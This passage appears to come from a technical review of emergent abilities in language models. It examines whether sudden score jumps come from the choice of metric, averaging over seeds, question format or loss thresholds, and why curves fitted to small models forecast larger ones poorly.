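Here $x$ is an example, $b$ is a direction, $\nabla L(x)$ is the slope of the loss on that example, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters between two saved copies of the model. Each term multiplies the steepness of the loss in one direction by how far the model moved in that direction. The full method adds a correction for curvature. Finally, for each direction, POLCA groups examples whose loss fell in a similar pattern over time.

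One test of POLCA used a model with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a 1. In the purest of these groups, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the purest POLCA group. In 35.5% of the POLCA groups, learning sped up most sharply after the overall loss had gone flat. This happened in none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

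In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups that matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

The addition result is good evidence that an average can hide the learning of a particular skill. The 35.5% figure is less convincing as a count of sudden jumps. The researchers date a breakthrough to the moment when learning speeds up most, and every curve has such a moment, even if the speed-up is slight. POLCA also groups the tokens separately for up to 50 directions, which gives it more chances to produce a very pure group.

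Both models are tiny, and each experiment follows a single model through training rather than comparing models of different sizes. A jump in one setting doesn't imply a jump in the other. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* found that scores on its breakthrough tasks jumped from one model size to the next, even though the models learned the same tasks gradually during training.

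### Averages over seeds

Averaging over seeds combines runs at the same model size, so it doesn't spread a jump across sizes as a moving average does. It can still mislead if some runs learn the task and others don't. Zhao and colleagues trained enough runs to see this happen. In the table, width is the number of values a model uses to represent each token.

| Task | Models | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
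| Add 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | 6 layers, width 64 to 768; or width 512, 1 to 12 layers | 200 |
| Count in sequences of length 60 after training on lengths up to 30 | 4 layers, width 64 to 1,024; or width 512, 1 to 8 layers | 250 |
| Turn statements into questions by the correct rule of grammar | 3 to 6 layers, width 512 | 80 |
| Answer MMLU questions | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, partly reset and retrained | 80 (an appendix gives 20 for the larger model) |

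On addition, the runs at many sizes formed two clusters, one with low scores and one with high scores. As the models grew, the most common score leapt from the low cluster to the high one. The mean rose more gradually, because it combines the two:

$$\text{mean} = q\,h + (1-q)\,l$$

where $q$ is the share of runs that succeed, and $h$ and $l$ are the average scores of successful and failed runs. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 0, and the share that succeeds at five model sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. The mean rises in a straight line from 9% to 81%, although no run ever scores anything but 0 or 90%. Someone who trains just one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 0 to 90%, and luck decides where it falls. Most of the remaining chance goes to curves that rise and then fall back.

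A jump between two single runs can therefore be real for those models and still be a poor guide to the size at which the next developer will see it. A forecaster would need to estimate both the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run. But size did matter in the addition experiment, where no model of width 512 succeeded with fewer than three layers and successes appeared abruptly at three. Plotting one run per size could easily place this threshold too high, because most runs still failed just above it.

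On the counting task, the mean across runs fell and then rose as the models got wider. The successful runs improved steadily, and the dip in the mean came from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded.

Averaging over seeds doesn't always smooth the curve. In the grammar experiment, the researchers varied how much of the training data encouraged the correct rule. When that share reached 10%, the mean over 80 seeds jumped from near 0 to about 80%, but the individual runs still split into two groups, one at 0 and one between 80% and 100%.

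For MMLU, Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of Qwen models and continued training them on a mix of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies of the smaller model scored near 0 because they didn't answer in the required format, and the rest scored at or above the guessing rate. All copies of the larger model scored around the guessing rate or higher. Because the copies shared most of their original training, they are less independent than models trained from scratch.

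Large models may vary less between seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over many tasks, though averaging can hide a split between runs on any one task. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models trained from different seeds grew similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Results from hundreds of tiny models may therefore overstate how much seeds matter at larger scales.

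### The case for averaging checkpoints

The best evidence for smoothing comes from checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that a 1-billion-parameter model's scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, spanned 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. A developer who tests only the final checkpoint therefore gets a score that depends partly on when training happened to stop.

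One study measured whether averaging the last few checkpoints improves two kinds of prediction, using a continuous metric to score the models. One test used 60-million-parameter models, each trained on one of 25 datasets, to predict which datasets would produce better 1-billion-parameter models. When models were ranked by their average score on 30 tasks, averaging checkpoints at both sizes raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 68.9% to 71.3%.

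In the other test, they fitted curves to small models and predicted the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. The relative error for the 30-task average fell from 1.03% to 0.86%, and predictions improved on 20 of the tasks. The error on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 7.5% to 3.9%, but the error on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 7.7% to 8.9%. The gains are useful but modest, and a developer can't count on them for every task.

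Averaging a model's last few checkpoints is safer than taking a moving average across model sizes, because all the scores come from one model near the end of training. But the average understates the final model's ability if the model learns the skill during those checkpoints. Scores of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 would average 0.4, even though the final model can do the task. The average also doesn't show when a different seed would have ended up in another cluster.

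Heineman and colleagues also smoothed whole training curves, to predict from partly trained models which would be better at the end. They used an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score with the previous average:

$$S_t = \lambda y_t + (1-\lambda)\,S_{t-1}$$

At almost any point in training, a moving average of checkpoint scores predicted the final ranking better than a single checkpoint did. However, averaging delays the response to a jump. An exponential moving average that gives the newest score a weight of $\lambda = 0.2$ cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a third, but five scores after a step from 0 to 1, it has reached only 0.67.

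Averaging over more tasks does not always help. Heineman and colleagues found that some single tasks, including TriviaQA, were easier to predict than averages over groups of tasks. A selection of 16 MMLU subjects, chosen because their score differences between models were large relative to their noise, ranked training datasets more reliably than the full benchmark. Forecasters can do better by removing a noisy task than by averaging it with the rest.

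### What a raw plot should show

People can misread raw plots too. *Visual Inference and Graphical Representation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Korting, Lieberman and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people spot jumps in economics graphs. When each point was an average over a wide range of data, people missed fewer real jumps but reported more false ones. Adding fitted lines may also have increased false reports. The researchers recommend starting with narrow ranges and no fitted line. When experts saw graphs drawn this way, they reported a jump in just under 8% of the graphs that had none. Their task was easier than reading a scaling plot, because they knew where to look for the jump.

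A scaling plot should show every run as its own point. If 100 runs score 0 and 100 score 90%, the mean is 45% with a standard error of 3.2 points, so a plot of the mean alone puts a narrow error bar around a score that no run achieved. Where a developer trained only one model, the plot can show its last few checkpoints as smaller points. Heineman and colleagues found that benchmarks with noisy checkpoints also tended to vary more between seeds, but checkpoints don't replace runs with other seeds.

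Each benchmark needs its number of questions beside it, and each score needs an error bar. For a score $p$ on $n$ questions, the usual standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This formula wrongly gives an error of zero when the score is zero, where the bar should reach up to about $3/n$.

Error bars based only on the number of questions leave out differences between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a sampling error of ±3.4 points on a 1,000-question test, and variation between fine-tuning runs that was about twice as large. If the two are independent, the combined error is about ±7.6 points.

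A horizontal line should mark the floor, so that readers can see which models scored clearly above it. Any smoothed line should be drawn over the visible points, with its method and window stated, and should stop where the window runs out of data. Drawing it with two or three windows lets readers check whether its shape depends on the choice of window.

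## Whether sharp changes survive a continuous metric

Wei's and Schaeffer's explanations lead to different predictions for a task on which small models do no better than guessing and large ones do well. Suppose the same models answer the same questions, but the all-or-nothing score is replaced with a continuous one, such as the probability each model gives to the correct answer. If the metric created the jump, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue, the new score should rise steadily from the smallest model upwards. Wei and colleagues hold that small models lack the ability, so the new score should stay at the guessing level until about the scale at which the old score starts to rise.

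The experiment works only if the continuous score measures the ability being tested. A model may assign more probability to the correct answer just because it has learned what answers usually look like. The score then improves smoothly while the model still can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

### A threshold at a certain loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on models they had trained themselves. Their three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and each was trained on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, they ran a checkpoint of each model on 12 tests covering trivia, commonsense, reading comprehension, pronouns, exam questions and school mathematics, each in both languages.

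On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K. On these, scores stayed at the guessing level until the training loss had fallen to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to giving the actual next token a typical probability of 11%.

The team then rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability the models assigned to the correct option. That probability also rose only after the loss had fallen below the threshold, as we would expect if Wei is right.

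Du and colleagues gave credit on GSM8K only for a fully correct answer, and they didn't rescore it with a continuous metric. A solution takes several steps, so compounding errors could have kept the score near zero while accuracy on each step improved. The result under a continuous metric therefore covers two of the four tests, both multiple-choice exams.

It also rests on three training runs. The team trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, but all scored close to chance on the four tests. Public models could not provide more evidence, because the largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not released LLaMA's checkpoints. The three main models also showed similar thresholds on three BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

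Du and colleagues found a bend, where a flat line starts to slope upwards, rather than a leap from one level to another. The bend barely affects the correlation coefficient between loss and score, which ranged from −0.83 to −0.90 on the four threshold tests and was −0.96 or stronger on the rest.

### Loss instead of compute

A developer can spend the same compute on a larger model or on more training text, and the resulting models can differ in loss. When Du and colleagues plotted scores against compute, the three models followed separate curves on most tests. The curves merged when they plotted scores against loss instead, so a small model late in training and a large one early in training scored about the same if they predicted text equally well.

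Plotting performance against compute shows how much compute a developer must use before an ability appears. Plotting it against loss instead shows how well a model must predict text before it can do the task, but not how much compute it takes to reach that loss.

This may explain why the size at which an ability appears differs so much between model families. Du and colleagues mention LLaMA-13B, which beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text. They combine a loss threshold, $\eta$, with the usual power law for models trained on a fixed amount of text:

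$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad N^* = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however large the model, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants. $N^*$ is the size at which the model crosses the loss threshold $\eta$, and it is very sensitive to $L_\infty$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\eta$ is 0.5 above $L_\infty$, the model needs 1,024 times $N_0$ parameters to reach the threshold. If a better training method lowers $L_\infty$ by 0.05, it needs only about 395 times $N_0$ to reach the same threshold.

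Plotting performance against loss instead of compute doesn't create the bend. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, so a bend at a loss of 2.2 also appears at some level of compute, though the slope after it will differ.

The loss value of 2.2 applies only to these models, since loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability. Early in training, LLaMA-65B did worse than smaller LLaMA models with the same loss. Du and colleagues suspect this is because Meta smoothed the published loss curves, but they couldn't check. They also cite earlier work in which models with the same loss performed differently after fine-tuning.

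### What a guesser scores

One continuous metric did improve before the threshold. The Brier score of Du and colleagues' models fell, which normally means better predictions, while their accuracy on MMLU was still 25%. For a question with several options, this version of the score adds up the squared errors on all of them:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_i (y_i - p_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to option $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

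A model can halve its Brier score on four-option questions without gaining any knowledge. If it always gives option A a probability of 100%, it scores 0 when A is correct and 2 when it isn't, which averages 1.5 if each letter is correct equally often. If it instead gives every option 25%, it always scores 0.75. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress, and their models scored below 0.75 only after crossing the loss threshold.

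They apply the same reasoning to the 2023 experiment in which jumps by Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score. From the size of the plotted scores, they infer that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had divided by the number of options. A model that gave every option equal probability would then score 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. If the inference is right, the smooth improvement among the smaller models may show only that they became less overconfident. That would remove much of the best evidence that a continuous metric smooths jumps on multiple-choice tasks.

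A model can have some ability and still get a worse Brier score than a guesser. If it puts all its probability on one of four options and is right 40% of the time, it scores 1.2, far worse than the guesser's 0.75, even though guessing would be right only 25% of the time. The Brier score therefore needs to be read alongside accuracy. In Du and colleagues' runs, both stayed at the guessing level until the threshold.

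### From the log-probability to accuracy

Schaeffer and his co-authors on the 2023 paper returned to multiple-choice tests a year later with a larger team. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), they used five families of public models and 12 benchmarks to trace the calculation that turns a model's raw output into a benchmark score and find where the link with compute weakens.

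The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. This is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed. Taking the exponential gives the probability itself, $p^{\text{Vocab}}$. The next step is to divide by the total probability of the listed options, which ignores everything else the model might have written:

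$$p^{\text{Choices}}(\text{correct}) = \frac{p^{\text{Vocab}}(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p^{\text{Vocab}}(\text{option}_i)}$$

Accuracy on the question is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

The division brings in the wrong options. Suppose a question has two options, and five models of increasing size give the correct one a probability of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16%. The logarithm of this probability rises in equal steps, so the trend is perfect. But the probability of the wrong option goes up and down:

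| Model | Correct option | Wrong option | Correct option's share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1% | 0.5% | 67% | 1 |
| Second | 2% | 3% | 40% | 0 |
| Third | 4% | 3% | 57% | 1 |
| Fourth | 8% | 12% | 40% | 0 |
| Largest | 16% | 4% | 80% | 1 |

The rank correlation with model size is 1 for the correct option's probability, 0.2 for its share and 0 for accuracy. Someone who could forecast the correct option's probability exactly would still not know which models get the question right.

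Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this happens in practice by calculating, for each question, the correlation between the score and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a rank correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. Converting it to a probability doesn't change the rank correlation, because the order of the models stays the same. After dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed options, only 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

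Part of the last fall is built into the statistic. Suppose the models in a large family all get a question wrong up to some size and right from then on. If a share $q$ of them get it right, the rank correlation between accuracy and compute is

$$r = \sqrt{3q(1-q)}$$

The correlation is 0.87 if the switch from wrong to right comes halfway, but it drops below 0.75 if fewer than a quarter or more than three-quarters of the models succeed. A question can therefore fail the 0.75 test on accuracy even if every model above a certain scale gets it right and every model below that scale gets it wrong. This doesn't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, because a share of probability is continuous.

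The 2023 paper showed that a continuous metric can make a curve look smooth. The 2024 results concern predictability rather than sharpness, and show that the curve may be no easier to predict. The Brier score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options, just as accuracy does, so switching to it can't restore the lost correlation with compute.

Could the division also create a jump? With two options, the logit of the correct option's share is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

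$$\ln\frac{p^{\text{Choices}}}{1-p^{\text{Choices}}} = \ln p^{\text{Vocab}}(\text{correct}) - \ln p^{\text{Vocab}}(\text{wrong})$$

If both log-probabilities rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, their difference also changes linearly. On a single question, a share that stays at the guessing rate of 50% over several model sizes and then climbs therefore requires a bend in at least one of the two lines. The division can make a steady trend erratic, but it can't produce this pattern from two straight lines.

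*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* found that the correct options on almost all BIG-bench tasks became steadily more probable. Du and colleagues object that the same work found wrong options becoming more probable too, and that the two separated only near the end of training. Schaeffer's team likewise found that correct and wrong options tend to gain probability together as compute grows. Researchers on both sides of the dispute thus agree that the probability of the correct answer alone is a poor measure of whether a model can choose it.

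To predict accuracy, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to the probability of each wrong option on each question. They left this for future work, and it may be hard because the probabilities of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct answer.

### When the question format is the obstacle

A model can also fail because it hasn't learned to answer the kind of question the test uses. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), using 56 public models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. "Training on the test task" means training on material that resembles a benchmark's tasks, such as sets of questions and answers. It is legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves, but some developers do far more of it than others.

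For the same compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards the gap was half a point on each test and no longer statistically significant.

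To locate the jump, they fitted a curve that stays at the guessing rate $r$ up to a certain amount of compute and then rises in a straight line:

$$A = r + \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e)$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is training compute and $c_e$ marks the threshold. They fitted it to the older models at several points during fine-tuning. They also fitted a plain straight line.

| Task examples seen | Compute at which MMLU scores leave the guessing rate (FLOP) | $R^2$ of the straight line |
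|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.95 |

The threshold fell to about 1/23 of its original level, roughly from the scale of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to that of a 410-million-parameter one. Results on GSM8K were similar. The researchers wrote in an abstract on their institute's website that emergent behaviour "largely vanish[es]" after the adjustment. They wrote in the conference paper that it disappears gradually, which fits the results better because the fitted threshold moved but didn't go away.

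On MMLU, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still saw a sharp improvement when they used the Brier score, a continuous metric, so the metric wasn't the cause. This agrees with Du and colleagues. The scores rose more smoothly when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced the lettered options with a cloze test, which checks which option's text the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. They still scored this test by accuracy.

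They also did the reverse on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a commonsense test. Newer models had no significant advantage in the usual cloze format, but rewriting the questions in the style of MMLU gave them an advantage of 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning all the models on multiple-choice questions reduced that advantage to about 1 point on each test.

Fine-tuning results alone can't show whether the extra training revealed an ability or taught it. This is a serious problem for GSM8K, because 600,000 worked examples can teach a model a lot of mathematics. On MMLU, small models do better in the cloze format without extra training, which helps show that much of what looked like missing knowledge was difficulty with lettered answers.

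*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) offers more direct evidence that a model can know a fact before it can retrieve it in a given question format. It tracks when facts become retrievable in different formats during training. Models could complete sentences and fill in blanks at 70,000 training steps, answer open questions at 85,000 and answer multiple-choice questions at 99,000, but they couldn't answer negated multiple-choice questions until 868,000. Even after models learned the multiple-choice format, only 72% of the tested facts that had already emerged in another format became available as multiple-choice answers by the expected step.

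The multiple-choice format can't explain all of Du and colleagues' thresholds either. In their runs, scores on the reading test RACE rose from the start, although RACE, like MMLU, uses multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt. They think the difference is due to difficulty, because RACE gives the model the passage it needs while MMLU requires broad knowledge. GSM8K has no lettered options, yet its scores began to rise at about the same loss as MMLU's.

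### A sudden change in a very small model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for jumps in a very small model. A phase transition is an abrupt change in how a system is organised, as when water turns to steam. Hong and Hong trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, in five runs with different seeds. At each checkpoint, they generated text from it and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

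Between about epochs 230 and 250 of a 600-epoch run, several measures changed together. The number of different incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 and then fell sharply. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters in the same period. The loss fell smoothly throughout. All five runs behaved similarly, whereas runs on other small-model tasks have split into clusters of successes and failures.

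Although Hong and Hong present their measures as continuous, and so as safe from the 2023 criticism, all of them depend on an all-or-nothing decision, because a word with one wrong letter counts as incorrect. The model also normally wrote the most likely character at each step, so its output could change abruptly when one character became more likely than another, even if both probabilities had changed slowly.

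Hong and Hong's main statistic, the index of dispersion $D$, has a further problem. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. For rare, independent events, $D$ is close to 1. During training, $D$ for correct words fell from near 1 to well below it, while $D$ for incorrect words rose towards 1. Hong and Hong interpret this reversal as a change from random to structured use of words.

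Simple arithmetic predicts the same reversal. If each word is correct with probability $c$, independently of the others, the counts in a 21-word window give

$$D_{\text{correct}} = \frac{21\,c(1-c)}{21\,c} = 1-c \qquad\qquad D_{\text{incorrect}} = \frac{21\,c(1-c)}{21\,(1-c)} = c$$

When 10% of words are correct, $D$ is 0.9 for correct words and 0.1 for incorrect ones. When 90% are correct, the values swap. A rising share of correct words is enough to cause this reversal, even if the share rises gradually and the arrangement of the words does not change. $D$'s agreement with the other statistics is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

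The experiment also provides little evidence about scaling because it covers only one model size. It can show a change during training but not a jump between sizes, and GPT-3 has nearly 50,000 times as many parameters as the model tested. Krakauer and colleagues would look for a new organisation inside the network, which a count of generated words can't reveal. They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive. In that work, the statistical structure of an image network's weights changed at the same point as a peak in its test loss.

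### Which jumps depend on the metric

A continuous metric removes a jump when small models already got part of the answer right, as with GPT-3's arithmetic. A switch from wrong to right on one multiple-choice question can also be an effect of the metric.

The flat stretch on MMLU appears in accuracy, the probability of the correct option and a properly read Brier score, so it isn't an effect of the metric. It depends heavily on the question format. Small models do fail to answer lettered questions, which matters to anyone who needs a model to do that, but this failure is a misleading guide to what they have learned. A cloze test or a little task training gives a better measure of that.

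A few sharp changes, including the kink in the loss on phonetic transliteration and the sharp rises in small attention models, appear in the probability of the correct answer itself, so neither an all-or-nothing metric nor a lettered format can have caused them.

It is still unclear whether the threshold on mathematics problems such as GSM8K survives a continuous metric. A test would compare the probabilities the model assigns to the steps of correct solutions and of plausible wrong ones at each checkpoint. If the correct steps gradually became more probable than the wrong ones from early in training, exact match would be hiding the progress. If no difference appeared until the loss reached the threshold, the bend would be real, and partial credit would not have revealed it earlier.

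## Whether curves fitted to small models forecast large ones

Forecasters predict a larger model's score by fitting a curve to the scores of smaller models, so whether a sudden rise surprises them depends on the curve they chose. Two curves can give nearly the same scores for the small models and still differ by more than 100 points for a larger one.

### Three curves through the same four points

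Suppose a developer trains models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and each doubling adds one unit of capability on the logistic curve described earlier. The models score 0.7, 1.8, 4.7 and 11.9%. The developer then trains a model ten times the size of the largest, and it scores 79%. Three forecasters who fitted different curves to the first four scores would have predicted very different scores for the larger model.

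| Curve fitted to the four smaller models | R² on those models | Prediction at 80 billion parameters | Actual score minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, linear size axis | 0.995 | 129% | −50 points |
| Log-linear line | 0.88 | 22% | +56 points |
| Logistic curve | 1.00 | 79% | 0 |

A forecaster who fit a log-linear line, the kind used in PaLM's two-point projection, would report a jump of 56 points. One who fit a line on a linear axis would have predicted an impossible score and would report a result far below the forecast. One who fit a logistic curve would see nothing unusual.

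A good fit to the small models doesn't show which forecast is right. The straight line on the linear axis explains 99.5% of the variance in their scores, but its forecast for the large model is off by 50 points. The logistic curve is more accurate here only because a logistic curve generated the scores. With real models nobody knows the true curve, and even someone who correctly guessed that it was logistic would have trouble estimating the rest of it from the flat part.

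### What the flat part leaves open

A logistic curve with an unknown top has three constants:

$$\text{score} = \frac{T}{1+e^{-k(x-m)}}$$

Here $x$ is the logarithm of model size, $T$ is the top of the curve, $k$ is its steepness and $m$ is its midpoint. Far below the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so

$$\text{score} \approx T e^{-km}\, e^{kx}$$

Early scores are enough to estimate the steepness $k$ and the product $Te^{-km}$, but not the top $T$ and the midpoint $m$ separately, because a lower top with an earlier midpoint gives almost the same scores. Statisticians say that $T$ and $m$ are not identifiable from such data.

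The four scores from the example show how wide the range of possible curves can be:

| Top of the curve | Midpoint (billion parameters) | Scores at 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion (%) | Score at 80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 | 0.67, 1.80, 4.74, 11.92 | 79% |
| 50% | 17 | 0.64, 1.80, 4.85, 11.84 | 46% |
| 30% | 10 | 0.53, 1.68, 4.93, 11.86 | 29% |

On the four smaller models, the curves never differ by more than 0.2 points. If the test had 1,000 questions, each difference would be less than 0.6 standard errors. Nobody could tell from the scores which curve was right, yet the predictions for the large model range from 29% to 79%.

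*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem affects all S-shaped curves, not only the logistic. Every such curve combines growth with a brake that eventually stops it, and early data contain little information about the brake. In one example, the brake has no effect until the curve is halfway to its top, so even unlimited, perfectly accurate data from below that point would be equally consistent with every possible top. The paper also warns that choosing a formula with few constants gives only "spurious certainty", because the estimate of the top then comes from the choice of formula rather than from the data.

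Studies of biological growth have run into the same problem. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) fitted growth curves to simulated early measurements of cell clusters, and could conclude only that the final size must exceed the largest size observed. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) used data that extended to the middle of the growth period and could estimate the top of a logistic curve, but with an extremely wide margin of error.

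S-curves fitted to small models also tend to forecast too low. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. Someone who fitted such a curve to a dangerous ability would tend to underestimate that ability in larger models.

On many tests a forecaster can set the curve's upper limit at 100%, which leaves two constants to estimate. But the prediction then depends on the curve's steepness, which is estimated from only a handful of correct answers. Some tests also contain questions whose official answers are wrong or ambiguous, which keeps even a perfect model below 100%.

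### What a broken power law adds

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a more flexible curve. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Their formula joins several such lines with smooth bends, which they call breaks. With a single break, it is

$$y = a + \frac{b}{x^{c_0}\,\big[1+(x/d)^{1/f}\big]^{cf}}$$

Here $y$ is the measure of performance, such as an error rate, and $x$ is the scale. The constant $a$ is the limit that $y$ approaches at unlimited scale, $b$ sets the height of the curve, and $c_0$ sets the slope of its first segment. Three more constants describe the break. Its position is $d$, the change in slope is $c$, and the width of the bend is $f$, with a smaller $f$ giving a sharper bend. Each further break multiplies the denominator by another factor like the one in square brackets, with its own three constants.

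Unlike an ordinary power law, a broken power law can change direction or start slowly and then speed up on linear axes. It needs six constants for one break and nine for two, so the four models in the example above are too few to determine even the version with one break.

The extra constants improved predictions in the researchers' tests. The researchers fitted five formulas to results from smaller training sets and compared the formulas' predictions for larger ones. Their own formula had the lowest error on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while the next best formula had the lowest error on 14% and 10%. But in most of these tests, the data used for fitting already included the region around a break. The tests therefore show that the formula can follow a curve after a break, but not that it can predict a break in advance.

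This follows from the formula. Well before a break, $x/d$ is small, so the term in brackets is close to 1 and the three constants for that break have almost no effect on the data. The sharper the bend, the smaller the effect. Suppose the slope changes by 2 and a model is at half the scale of the break. A gradual bend ($f = 1$) has already cut the removable part of the error by 56% at that scale, while a sharp one ($f = 0.1$) has cut it by only 0.02%, which no realistic benchmark could detect.

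Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers and found that the error began to fall much faster once the training set reached about 415 examples. They averaged more than 1,000 seeds at each size, so their data had far less noise than most scaling data. Even so, they could predict the later part of the curve only after including runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break at about 415.

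A single best-fitting curve doesn't show how many other curves would have fitted nearly as well. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticizes both ordinary and broken power laws for this and describes their extrapolations as inherently uncertain. A larger model's score is surprising only if it falls outside the range of reasonable predictions, and many claims of a jump don't include that range.

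### How many tasks follow a simple curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks on which an earlier project had tested its models. The horizontal axis was validation loss, a model's average loss on text kept out of its training. They looked for scores that follow an exponential curve,

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where $y$ is the score and $x$ measures how badly the model predicts the validation text. Scores on 18 of the tasks, or 39%, stayed close to a curve of this kind. On the other 28, they fell with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or broke through suddenly.

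Only some of the 61% of tasks classed as irregular show jumps, because breakthroughs are just one of the five irregular patterns. The researchers count breakthroughs as irregular because an S-curve can fit them but is hard to extrapolate. Some of the other irregular tasks might look regular with different models. For example, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a second project whose models covered a narrow range of loss. The trend was clearer in the first project, whose models covered a wider range.

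The choice of validation text also changed the results. The researchers compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On the commonsense test HellaSwag, both groups followed the same curve when the validation text came from C4. When it was code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, the same switch reversed which group appeared better. If a developer changes the training text between the small models and the large one, the large model may therefore be far above the curve with one validation text and close to it with another.

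Details of the experiment also affected the shape of the curve. On CommonsenseQA, one of ten tasks that appeared in both projects, scores changed direction as models improved in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second. The first project used fewer answer choices, among other differences.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, replaced formulas with a small neural network that predicts the rest of a training run from the first 20%. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves. Logistic curves and broken power laws had about four times as much error on new model families as on new seeds of familiar ones, even though both formulas were given the true future loss. The network also gives a range with each prediction, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained 78%.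 But each forecast follows one model through training, which is easier than predicting a larger model that nobody has trained.

### From compute straight to accuracy

A team at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted a formula with just two constants:

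$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad Q = e^{-A/C^{\alpha}}$$

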